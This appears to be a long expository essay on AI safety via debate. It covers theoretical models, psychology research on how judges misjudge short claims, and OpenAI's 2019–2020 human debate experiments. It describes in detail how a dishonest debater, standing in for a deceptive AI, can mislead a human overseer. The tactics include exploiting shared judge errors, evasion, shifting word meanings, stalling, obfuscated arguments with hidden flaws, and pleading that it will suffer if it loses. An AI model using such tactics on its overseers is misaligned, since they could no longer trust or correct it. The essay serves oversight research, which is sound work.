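The format had made the misunderstanding harder to notice. Irving and Askell worried that judges might recognise a human liar by signs such as hesitation, so the debaters wrote most of the transcript with little input from the layperson and then showed it to other judges. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout. The questions help an honest debater find out what the judge has misunderstood, but they also help a dishonest one find the judge's weaknesses. Irving still thought experiments should reveal as much about the judge as possible. If debate is safe only while the debaters know little about the judge,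 it may fail when the debaters are very capable.

### When every statement is true

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, used a mathematical model of debate to study when giving the true answer is the best strategy. In their model, a long list of facts describes the world, and the correct answer depends on some of them. Both debaters know all the facts, but the judge knows only how likely each possible world is. After stating their answers, the debaters take turns revealing one fact each. They can't lie about a fact, because the judge could check it and punish the liar. The judge then forms an estimate from the revealed facts, and the debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins.

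The main result is that a debate with *N* rounds favours the truth if the answer depends on at most *N* facts. Each debater can reveal *N* facts, so an honest debater can show the judge everything relevant, whatever the opponent does. But if the answer depends on *N* + 1 facts, the judge's error can be as large as the scale allows.

Suppose a bridge is safe only if all eleven of its bolts are sound, and each debater can reveal ten facts. The bridge is safe, and the honest debater shows that ten of the bolts are sound. The dishonest debater reveals ten true facts about the paint. The judge must guess whether the last bolt is sound, and if most bolts of this kind are faulty, the judge will conclude that the bridge is probably unsafe. Both debaters said only true things, and the judge calculated correctly from what they revealed.

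However, Kovařík and Carey assume that the judge treats the revealed facts as if the debaters had not selected them, so this judge doesn't ask why the dishonest debater talked about paint. A shrewder judge would suspect that the last bolt is sound, since otherwise the debater who called the bridge unsafe would have mentioned it. The model also leaves out the kind of narrowing that Irving and colleagues had in mind, in which a debater makes a broad claim, such as "all the bolts are sound", and challenges the opponent to find an exception. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical for the success of debate, so their result mainly shows what can go wrong without them.

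The paper gives two more examples of difficult questions. In one, the answer depends on whether the number of facts with a certain property is odd or even. A single missing fact can reverse the answer, so the judge either learns nothing until the end or switches sides with every new fact. In the other, a debater can reveal an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The judge's estimate drops to zero on hearing the problem, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the solution. With enough such problems, a dishonest debater can stall until the honest one has no turns left for the question itself.

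Debate works better in the model if the facts are independent pieces of evidence, as the advantages and disadvantages of a car roughly are. Each debater then reveals the strongest evidence for one side, and the order of speaking makes no difference. In other debates, researchers can check for error by running the debate twice, with a different side speaking last each time, and comparing the judge's final estimates. In the model, the worst possible error is at least half the difference between the two estimates, so a large difference is a bad sign. A small difference doesn't prove that the estimates are right, because both could be wrong in the same direction.

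Irving and colleagues had proposed that when a question is too large for the debate, a debater could win by admitting ignorance and showing that the ignorance is justified. For example, if a debate about a game is limited to 100 moves, Alice can say that the game can't be settled in that time. She then plays to delay the end, and Bob refutes her if he wins before the limit. The judge has to set the standard carefully, because if admitting ignorance wins too easily, the debaters will never answer anything.

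### How play can amplify or shrink a judge's errors

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier that would remove a good judge's biases and extend their reasoning, but make a poor judge's weaknesses worse. They suspect that a threshold of ability separates the two cases, but they call this only an intuition and say the threshold might differ from question to question. A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how both effects can arise. Psychologists had studied real judges' error rates on short claims in experiments.

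Suppose that a dishonest debater defends a false answer. At each of *d* levels, this debater can choose which of *b* subclaims will carry the falsehood, and the honest debater has to follow. There are then *b*<sup>*d*</sup> possible final claims, all of them false. The judge wrongly accepts each one with probability *e*, independently of the others, and the dishonest debater knows which ones the judge would accept. The honest debater is safe only if the judge would reject them all, so the dishonest debater wins with probability

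1 − (1 − *e*)^(*b*<sup>*d*</sup>).

With an error rate of 1% and three choices at each level, the probability grows quickly.

| Levels | Possible final claims | Dishonest debater wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 | 9% |
| 3 | 27 | 24% |
| 4 | 81 | 56% |
| 5 | 243 | 91% |

A judge who is right about 99 claims in 100 would therefore be fooled in most debates with four levels. To keep the dishonest debater's chance of winning at 1%, the judge could get only about one claim in 8,000 wrong. In the debate about prime numbers below 100, Alice had 75 false claims to choose from, so if the judge got 1% of claims wrong, she would have a 53% chance of finding one the judge would accept.

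Bob's rebuttal, "91 is 7 times 13", changes this calculation. Suppose that the honest debater can rebut any false final claim, and that the judge fails to accept 1% of these rebuttals, independently of the first error. The dishonest debater now needs a claim on which the judge makes both errors, which has a probability of 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. With 81 final claims to choose from, the dishonest debater's chance of winning falls from 56% to 0.8%. However, the honest debater may not be able to give a rebuttal if the debate has a fixed number of turns and the dishonest debater has the last one.

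The same effect appears if both debaters have choices throughout the debate. Suppose that they take turns choosing between two options, with the dishonest debater first and the honest one last. Let *p* be the probability that the judge would wrongly decide a given final claim in the dishonest debater's favour. At the last turn, the honest debater loses only if both options are bad, which has probability *p*². One turn earlier, the dishonest debater needs only one of two such positions to be winning. The probability of this is

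1 − (1 − *p*²)².

An error rate of 10% therefore becomes about 2% after one pair of moves. Applying the formula again to the 2% gives about 0.08% after two pairs. The next table compares these rates with those for debates in which the dishonest debater chooses last.

| Judge's error rate | Honest debater last: one pair | Honest debater last: two pairs | Dishonest debater last: one pair | Dishonest debater last: two pairs |
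|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.08% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| 45% | 36% | 25% | 49% | 54% |
| 70% | 74% | 80% | 83% | 94% |

If the honest debater chooses last, longer debates reduce the error when *p* is below about 0.618 and increase it when *p* is above. If the dishonest debater chooses last, the threshold is about 0.382. At an error rate of 45%, whether longer debates help or harm therefore depends only on who chooses last. *A min-max random game on a graph that is not a tree* (Cardona-Tobón, Sturm and Swart, 2024) traces this threshold to work by Pearl in 1980. *Minimax functions on Galton-Watson trees* (2018) describes Pearl's result for games with any fixed number of options at each turn. With three options instead of two, the thresholds are about 0.68 and 0.32, so the last player's advantage is larger.

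In *Golden games*, Larsson and Babichenko (2019) proved the result for two options and also studied how easily the winner can change. Exactly at the threshold, changing a single, well-chosen final outcome would have let the loser of a very long game win in about 77% of cases. Away from the threshold, the chance that any fixed number of changes could change the winner falls towards zero as the game gets longer. So if judges made independent errors at a rate well below the threshold, a few extra mistakes would be unlikely to change the winner of a long debate.

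This supports the hope that debate can work with imperfect judges, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed protocols that tolerate random errors. But the calculation assumes that the errors are independent. One problem is that different lines of argument often lead to the same final claim. Cardona-Tobón and colleagues studied a version of the game in which the order of the last player's choices doesn't matter, only how often that player chooses each option, so the last player has fewer distinct outcomes to aim for. In their simulations, the share of outcomes that must favour this player rises from 38% to about 71%. If the last player is the honest debater, the judge's error rate would have to stay below about 29% instead of 62%.

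Systematic errors do more damage. Suppose that the judge is wrong about 10% of final claims, but that whenever one of the honest debater's last two options fails, the other fails too. The second option then doesn't help, and the probability that both fail is 10%, instead of the 1% it would be if they failed independently. The dishonest debater can still choose between different positions, so the overall error rises to 19% after one pair of moves. If the same is true at every level, it reaches 34% after two pairs. For the error to stay at 10% after one pair of moves, the honest debater's second option would have to fail in only about half of the cases in which the first one does.

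A strong dishonest debater would look for places where the errors cluster, as the successful lies about handwritten digits clustered on 8 and 9. The traveller who is convinced that no passport office delivers within two weeks is another example. Bob could quote the office's website, its printed brochure or a friend who received a passport in ten days, but the traveller may reject all three for the same reason.

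## 2019: What psychology knew about people judging short claims

Psychologists can study how often people misjudge a short claim, and whether a good reply corrects them, without using any AI. Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that AI researchers should not wait for better language models to find out. They proposed experiments in which people play every role in a debate, each designed to answer the question "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?"

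It is hard to test whether honesty wins debates. If experimenters pick debaters at random, honesty may win only because nobody has yet learned to lie well. Irving and Askell therefore wanted debaters to practise against each other and experimenters to keep those who won most, although a better lie might still exist. They also wanted questions with a known answer and a plausible wrong one, and some facts that the judge can check.

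Irving and Askell gave one example, from an informal debate at OpenAI about how fast quantum computers can find inputs that make a logical circuit output "true". The liar described a fast algorithm. The honest debater showed that one of its steps kept the sum of certain numbers constant. Quantum mechanics requires the sum of their squares to stay constant instead, and the honest debater quoted a sentence from Wikipedia to establish this. The liar was still offering excuses when the debate reached its word limit, but all the judges picked the honest debater. Irving and Askell presented the transcript as an illustration, not as data.

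In a 2018 talk, Askell said it was speculative that debate would remove a good judge's biases. That idea depends on people giving up a mistake once they hear what is wrong with it. By 2019, psychologists had measured many of the errors people make when judging short claims, but they had less often measured what happens after someone explains the error.

### Bad arguments for believable conclusions

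One of the first worries Irving and colleagues raised about human judges was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students short passages on current affairs and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true. The arguments were syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises. One of them, without the surrounding passage, was:

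- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. Every addictive thing might be an expensive cigarette, while other cigarettes are cheap and not addictive. The same premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. The researchers could therefore vary a conclusion's logic and believability separately. The table shows how often students said that the conclusion followed.

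| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. When logic and belief disagreed, only 27% of the answers were correct. In the second experiment, showing some students just the two premises, without the passage, made no significant difference. For the third, Evans and colleagues rewrote the instructions to stress that students should say "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically, and repeated this at the end. Students still accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions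 two thirds of the time. The effect also appears in newer samples. *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* used a short version of such a test and found 99% correct answers when belief agreed with logic and 55% when they conflicted.

Psychologists disagree about whether believing an argument's conclusion makes people reason worse or only makes them readier to call the argument valid. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants who had also rated their confidence. Overall, people could tell valid from invalid arguments about equally well whether or not they believed the conclusion, but they were readier to call an argument valid when they did. The result also varied with people's reasoning ability.

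If belief changes how willing people are to call an argument valid, but not how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones, then comparing two arguments might cancel the bias. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Verde and Handley, 2014) tested something close to this by showing people two syllogisms at once and asking which was valid. People showed no belief bias, although it appeared in three further experiments. Trippas and colleagues concluded that how an argument is presented affects how people reason about it. A debate also puts two sides before the judge, but usually one side's answer is much easier to believe than the other's.

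None of these experiments included an opponent who explained the flaw. In a debate, Bob could describe the world in which every addictive thing is an expensive cigarette. This might not be enough, because Evans and colleagues suggest that people may feel entitled to accept a believable conclusion as long as the premises don't contradict it. Bob would then have to convince the judge that the mere possibility of such a world makes the argument invalid. He could also repeat the argument's form with an absurd conclusion. If Alice argues that all flowers have petals and all roses have petals, so all roses are flowers, Bob can reply that all dogs have legs and all tables have legs, so all tables are dogs. People accepted invalid arguments about two thirds of the time when the conclusion was believable, but only about one time in ten when it was not. Bob's reply could therefore help the judge reject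 Alice's argument, provided the judge sees that the two have the same form.

The nearest evidence comes from students who discussed syllogisms with each other. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, by Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, reports two such studies in Argentina, with 239 and 115 undergraduates. Groups did better than individuals overall, but not on invalid syllogisms. Discussion alone therefore did not correct the error a dishonest debater would most like to use, which is accepting an invalid argument. A group may have contained nobody who saw the flaw, though, whereas a capable honest debater would see it.

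### An error that survives the correct answer

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

This is close to an ideal final claim for a debate, since almost anybody can do the arithmetic. Shane Frederick made the problem famous by including it in a short test of reasoning. He and Andrew Meyer later ran 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mainly on this problem. In their abstract, quoted in *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams* (2023), they report that many people keep the wrong answer even when confronted with simple arithmetic that contradicts it.

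*New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) reports how people did as Meyer and Frederick gave them more and more help. In one comparison, 13% of people solved the problem unaided, and 23% solved it after the warning "Be careful! Many people miss this problem". The researchers also told people that 10 cents was not the answer. In experiments where people could then revise their first answer, the share of correct answers rose by 16 to 22 percentage points. Even with this hint, many people, and in some experiments most, still got the problem wrong.

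Meyer and Frederick also tried giving away the answer, in a version of the problem with all the prices multiplied by 100. One group read, "Before responding, consider whether the answer could be $5" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless*, 2023). This more than doubled the success rate, but only to 31%. When the researchers stated that the answer was $5 and asked people to enter it, 77% did. According to *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn’t Easy To Overcome*, 18% still answered $10, and most of them were completely sure of it. Some of the 18% were probably clicking through a web survey without reading, which a paid judge would do less often.

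Meyer and Frederick suspect that people check their answers only roughly. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat $1.00, the difference is 90 cents, which is close to the required dollar. With the total fixed, the quick answer misses by more when the required difference is smaller. As the researchers reduced the required difference, people slowed down, and the success rate rose from 14% to 57%. A dishonest debater who knew this would choose falsehoods that are almost right.

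These results also weaken the earlier calculation in which rebuttals cut the dishonest debater's chance of winning from 56% to 0.8%, with 81 final claims to choose from. It assumed that accepting a false claim and rejecting its rebuttal were independent errors. But a person who finds 10 cents obvious may reject the correction for the same reason. If the judge rejected the rebuttal in half the cases where the claim had seemed right, the dishonest debater would win 33% of the time. (The figure of one half is only an illustration.)

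However, a hint that 10 cents is wrong gives no reason, like a debater who says only "my opponent is lying." Explanations seem to work better. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics* cites work by Isler and colleagues in which a short explanation of the bias improved answers, and work by Hoover and Healy in which people did better after first solving an equation with the same structure.

### Moses, repetition and familiar falsehoods

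Some errors come from careless reading. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described this effect in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). The effect depends on the false word being close to the true one, and nobody is fooled if the question names Nixon instead of Moses.

This is the easiest of the errors for an opponent to correct, because the judge already knows the relevant fact and Bob only has to say "Noah, not Moses". A general warning helps less, because a reader who expects a trick still has to find it. In a long debate, a dishonest debater could make many small substitutions like this, and Bob would have to notice each one that mattered.

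Repeating a claim can make it seem true even without evidence. In a 1977 experiment, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for statements repeated in every session, whether true or false, but not for new statements. *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) reported the effect even for statements that contradicted what participants knew.

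Warning people about the effect of repetition can reduce it but does not reliably remove it. A debater who restates a claim at every turn may therefore make the judge more likely to believe it, even if the opponent objects each time. The opponent may also have to repeat the claim to deny it. But in these experiments, repetition only modestly shifted people's ratings of statements they could not check. If the judge can look up the fact, familiarity should matter much less.

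### Telling a liar from an honest speaker

People are poor at detecting lies from how someone speaks. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. Judges without special aids or training classified 54% of statements correctly, when guessing would give 50%. They correctly classified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies. People whose jobs involve detecting deception did no better than others.

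Bond and DePaulo's figure suggests that the signs of lying that worried Irving and Askell, such as hesitation, help people only slightly in ordinary conditions. A debate that forces the liar to invent details quickly may produce stronger signs.

The 54% figure comes from judges who typically heard one speaker, had no way to check what the speaker said, and heard nobody contradict it. In debate terms, this is an especially bare form of consultancy, so the figure does not measure how well people judge debates. It does show that if a debate ends on a claim the judge cannot inspect, such as what one debater privately saw, the judge will do little better than guess.

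### When people accept a correct argument

*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) supports debate more directly. Participants tried puzzles that have a demonstrably correct answer but tempt people into a wrong one. In the first two experiments, they answered alone and then read an argument against their answer. Many who had been wrong changed to the correct answer, while hardly anyone switched to an incorrect one. The most confident participants were as likely to change their minds as the least confident.

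In two further experiments, one with adults and one with ten-year-olds, participants solved puzzles alone, then in groups, and then alone again. A group member who had the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident. Afterwards, many participants could solve new problems of the same kind, so they had understood the argument rather than just given in.

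Debate needs this asymmetry, in which good arguments move people towards the truth and bad arguments mostly fail to move them away from it. It also fits with people keeping their wrong answers to the bat-and-ball problem, because Meyer and Frederick's hint told them that they were wrong without telling them why. But Trouche and colleagues chose puzzles whose solutions people can recognise once they see them. The students in Argentina did not improve on invalid syllogisms after discussion, perhaps because it is harder to demonstrate that a conclusion doesn't have to follow than to demonstrate a sum. Nobody had optimised the arguments for the wrong answers either, so we can infer little about how people would respond to the best argument for a falsehood.

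### The remedies proposed in 2018

Irving and colleagues listed five things to try if people turned out to be inadequate judges.

One was to take a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. This works well against rare, independent mistakes. If each of three judges errs 1% of the time, the majority errs about 0.03% of the time. But if most people make the same mistake, voting makes it worse. In the third experiment by Evans and colleagues, students wrongly accepted believable but invalid arguments 67% of the time. If each judge had that chance of error on a claim, a majority of three would be wrong 75% of the time and a majority of eleven 88% of the time. Letting judges talk first could help if one of them has the right answer, as Trouche and colleagues found, but Massolo and colleagues show that it doesn't always. (Later theory about juries of judges tries to deal with shared mistakes.)

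Another remedy was to select better judges or give them more weight. Irving and colleagues cited work by Stanovich and West, who could partly predict belief bias from people's cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Torrens had found less bias in people who were better at thinking of other ways the premises could be true. Irving and Askell hoped to find "superjudges", like the superforecasters Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had identified, amateurs who for years predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals.

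However, Evans and colleagues gave each student in their third experiment two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one argument, 9 accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other. Students who got one right were barely more likely to get the other right, so a short test would have been useless for picking out the logical students. Selection also has to leave enough people, and Irving and Askell thought that aligning an advanced system might require thousands to tens of thousands of participants, for millions of short interactions or more.

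Training has better support. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing System 1*, describe recent studies in which short sessions stressing the logic behind a problem improved performance. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics* reports that some benefits last for months, but also notes contradictory results. Brief training in probability still improved forecasts after one or two years. But training teaches people to avoid errors that somebody has already identified. If judges learn to handle problems like the bat and the ball, a dishonest debater has a reason to look for a different kind of problem.

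The list also included better instructions or conditions. Irving and colleagues cited a finding that people score higher on science tests if they are asked what is known instead of what they believe. Studies disagreed about whether time pressure increases belief bias, and one study unexpectedly found that strong negative emotions reduced it. Telling people to be careful seems to help only a little. The strict instructions in the third experiment by Evans and colleagues left a large bias, and warnings about the bat-and-ball problem changed the success rate by between −9 and +17 percentage points.

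Finally, developers could identify questions that people judge badly and not use debate for them. Irving and Askell called this their most powerful intervention, since an AI system can often decline to answer or refer the question back to people. But developers would need to know where judges fail, and judges' confidence is a poor guide if most people who answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem are certain of it. Researchers can find where judges fail by testing them on questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

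Irving and colleagues added that a skilled honest debater would try to reduce the judge's biases and a skilled dishonest one would try to increase them, so the outcome depends on which is easier.

### Nobody was searching for the judge's weak points

All these error rates depend on which items the psychologists chose. The bat-and-ball problem is famous because it fools people, and Evans and colleagues picked conclusions that other students had rated as clearly believable or unbelievable. We therefore can't infer from these rates how often people would err on the claims that end an ordinary debate, and that error rate may be much lower.

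They may also understate what a dishonest debater could achieve. The experimenters fixed their items in advance and gave everyone similar ones. No experiment included an opponent who watched a judge's mistakes, searched for a claim the judge would get wrong, and prepared an answer to the correction. In the experiment with handwritten digits, a search of this kind found that the judge would readily mistake a 5 for an 8. Irving and Askell proposed debates in which a person would play the liar, but they warned that people might lie badly, out of reluctance or lack of practice, which could make an honest debater's win misleading.

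## 2019 to 2021: What happened when people played the dishonest debater

In the second half of 2019, researchers at OpenAI ran debates of the kind that Irving and Askell had proposed, in which people play both debaters and one of them has to lie. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the tactics that worked for the dishonest debaters and how the team changed the rules in response. By December 2020, the researchers had rules against most of these tactics, but none against a dishonest debater who builds an argument so large that neither debater can find the mistake in it.

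### Physics puzzles for judges who don't know physics

The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful thought but little mathematics. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and melts into that same weight of water. The debaters understood such puzzles well and the judges found them confusing, so the debaters could stand in for AI systems that know more than their human supervisors. One debater was honest throughout and defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one.

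The researchers avoided puzzles that a single decisive argument would settle. They also wanted answers that follow from understanding the problem. A puzzle about a Slinky didn't meet the second requirement. Videos show what the toy does, but the debaters and researchers couldn't easily find a convincing explanation of why.

At first, the debaters wrote free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The researchers planned to have workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judge the transcripts. They would compare these workers' accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing, or who had read one explanation of a right or wrong answer. But they worried that the workers would rush, so they switched to smart, motivated judges. These judges could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

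The team then dropped the statistical comparisons and set a stricter target. It wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes, and everyone involved to feel that dishonesty was a fundamental disadvantage. The researchers mostly tested the rules among themselves and changed them whenever they found a way to cheat. This exposed bad rules quickly, but it produced examples of tactics rather than win rates.

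### Evasion, and debates about one named claim

In free-text debates, a dishonest debater could avoid the weak parts of an argument. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater understood the question but asked what "the density varying" meant, and added a new question to take control of the exchange. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections a debater had answered. The debaters often repeated their most compelling point in slightly different words instead of narrowing their disagreement.

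The team therefore added the narrowing to the rules. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims and then list objections to each other's claims. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate. A debater can no longer change the subject, because the round is about one specific claim.

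In an interview on a podcast about AI safety research (Filan, 2021), Barnes said that a more careful judge would not have solved the problem. A layperson who hears two physicists each say the other has made a mistake can't tell which mistake to look into.

Other rules fixed smaller problems. The liar (Alice from here on) could make several correct claims that were misleading together, for example by breaking a physics problem down in an unhelpful way. The honest debater (Bob) then had no false claim to challenge, so the new rules let him dispute whether Alice's claims together supported her answer. Honest debaters also seemed to do worse when they only attacked the liar's framing of the problem, so both sides now had to present their own arguments at the same time.

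The researchers also switched from asking judges whether a claim was true to asking which of two answers to a question was better, because some claims aren't clearly true or false. France has no king, for example, so it's unclear whether "the king of France is bald" is false or merely confused.

The researchers made the task easier still by telling judges to assume that one debater never lied or misled. Good evidence of a single lie was therefore enough to decide the debate, and a judge could accept anything both debaters agreed on. But this works only if judges follow the instructions. Barnes told Filan that the experiments had assumed they would, and that a debater might persuade a real judge to ignore the rules. She gave the example, which she called silly, of a debater claiming it will suffer horribly if it loses.

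### Charging the debater who chooses

Someone has to choose which claim to debate in the next round. The judge could only guess, not knowing where the flaw is. In the 2019 rules, the dishonest debater chose, which made the test as hard as possible for the honest debater. Picking one of the debaters at random to choose is fairer, but Alice can then return to the same question every time she is picked, and the debate may never reach a claim the judge understands. Barnes told Filan that the researchers worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins, because debates that always end in a draw are useless.

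Barnes and Christiano describe the remedy in *Debate update*. After each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim. If only one is willing, that debater gives up that part of the score and chooses. If both are willing, a random draw decides between them. If neither is, the debate ends.

Suppose that exposing a flaw in the opponent's argument earns 20 points, that each choice costs one point, and that ten choices narrow an argument down to a single claim. (These figures are illustrative.)

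| | Bob searches Alice's false argument | Alice searches Bob's true argument |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of ten choices | −10 | −10 |
| Reward for exposing a flaw | +20 | 0 |
| Total | +10 | −10 |

Bob wins back the points he gives up because he knows where Alice's mistake is and can go straight to it. Alice can stall for as many rounds as she likes, but she loses a point each round and can't win it back, because Bob's argument contains no mistake for her to find.

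Debaters also had to be able to say how sure they were, which required a different way of scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Bob says 98% while Alice says 99.99%. A judge who rewards whoever is closer to the outcome will favour Alice whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead used a scoring rule that penalises an overconfident debater so heavily in the other 2% of cases that Bob does better on average.

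### The iceberg that changed its meaning

Once debates narrowed to a single claim, dishonest debaters began to exploit ambiguous words. The judge saw one small piece of an argument, so a debater could change a word's meaning from one piece to another. For example, there are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). A liar who says there are five can claim that three are no greater than 5 and that two are "between 5 and 10". The liar can defend both counts by including 5 in each.

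A less obvious case arose in a debate about an iceberg floating in a tub of water, with a large air bubble inside the ice. Alice, the dishonest debater, made two claims. The first was that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases. The second was that if its displacement increases, the water spills over.

Suppose the iceberg weighs 900 kilograms and the tub is full. The iceberg displaces 900 litres of water both before and after the air escapes, because the weight of the air is negligible. The part below the waterline changes from, say, 700 litres of ice and 200 litres of air to 900 litres of ice. The iceberg sinks lower, but nothing spills.

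| Meaning of "the iceberg" | "Its displacement increases" | "If its displacement increases, the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|
| Ice alone | True: from 700 to 900 litres | False: the extra ice only replaces air |
| Ice and air | False: 900 litres both times | True |

If Bob challenges the claim that the displacement increases, Alice says she meant the ice alone. If he challenges the claim that the water spills over, she says she meant the ice and the air. Either way, the debate ends on a claim that is true in the sense she gives it, so the judge can be right about that claim and still pick the wrong winner. Bob can try to explain that Alice has changed her meaning, but only in a few words, and to a judge who has just learned what displacement is. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably. They also couldn't simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters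 can't avoid being ambiguous either.

Their solution was cross-examination. The system saves a copy of each debater whenever that debater makes a statement, so there is a copy of Alice from when she mentioned the iceberg. Before Bob decides which step to challenge, he asks that copy whether she meant ice alone or ice and air.

- If the copy says "ice alone", Bob challenges the claim that the water spills over.
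- If it says "ice and air", he challenges the claim that the displacement increases.
- If its answers vary, he asks several times and shows the judge two that contradict each other.
- If it refuses to answer, he rephrases the question and then shows the judge the refusal.

The copy can't choose the convenient meaning because it doesn't know which step Bob is attacking. The questioning also takes none of the judge's time, since Bob passes on only the answers he wants to use. The researchers were less sure about refusals than about the other cases, and thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

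Barnes told Filan that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but this was impossible because an opponent can ask about far too many things. The idea of questioning an earlier version of a debater came from Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. In that theory, cross-examination extends what debate between perfect players can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Such a solution may be far too long for any transcript, but a saved copy of the debater that answers consistently about every part fixes the whole solution without anyone writing it down.

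The researchers could not save a copy of a human debater, so they needed substitutes for one. In the first substitute, a debater who got an unexpected answer could return the debate to the point where the ambiguous word first appeared, and the opponent had to settle on one meaning. This relies on good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back. In another, each debater had a teammate who waited outside and later answered the same question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. If the challenger's own teammate could tell the two answers apart, the challenger won. The researchers had not tried this version when they published it, and a reader soon noticed a loophole. A blind guess between two answers is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose has reason to challenge even without grounds.

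Cross-examination could also make training unstable. Alice's copies need to agree with each other, but Bob's copy of the same model must not be able to predict what they will agree on. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are identical, teammates can't confer in secret, and a team loses if its members choose differently. They suspected that cross-examination has no equilibrium, in which case self-play might never converge.

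### An argument with a mistake that nobody can find

All these rules help Bob use what he knows about where Alice's mistake is, but in one early debate the honest debater didn't know where the mistake was. Barnes was arguing both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that the water from one pipe would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was pretty sure that this was wrong but couldn't find the error.

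In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often create this situation on purpose. They called the result an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, and it meets four conditions.

1. A small number of false steps is enough to make the argument invalid.
2. The argument is so large that a simple search will probably miss the false steps.
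3. Neither debater knows where they are, so Bob can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.
4. The judge can't tell the argument from a long, correct one. In particular, someone defending a correct argument can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one.

An example from formal logic shows how to build one. Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks another claim, A, which both debaters think is as likely to be true as false, and she asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, "if A, then F" is, in logic, false when A is true and true when A is false. So exactly one of Alice's two assertions is false, but neither debater knows which.

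Alice can now defend each assertion in the same way. To support A, she picks a new fifty-fifty claim, B, and asserts "if B, then A" and "if that is so, then A". She supports "if A, then F" with another such claim, C. Exactly one of the resulting four assertions is false, and each is equally likely to be that one. Every further level doubles the number of assertions, but still only one is false.

| Levels | Final claims | Chance that a given final claim is false |
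|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |

With ten levels, Bob has to choose between two branches ten times without knowing which contains the mistake. In 1,023 debates out of 1,024, he challenges a true claim and loses. He gives up ten points for choosing, as in the earlier example, but his chance of the 20-point reward is now one in 1,024 instead of certain, so he loses nearly ten points on average.

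In an ordinary debate, Alice would choose relevant subclaims that sound like something an honest debater might say. Each should probably be true if her answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After doing this many times, she is either defending a claim that happens to be true or can easily defend her answer using the many substantial false claims that nobody has challenged.

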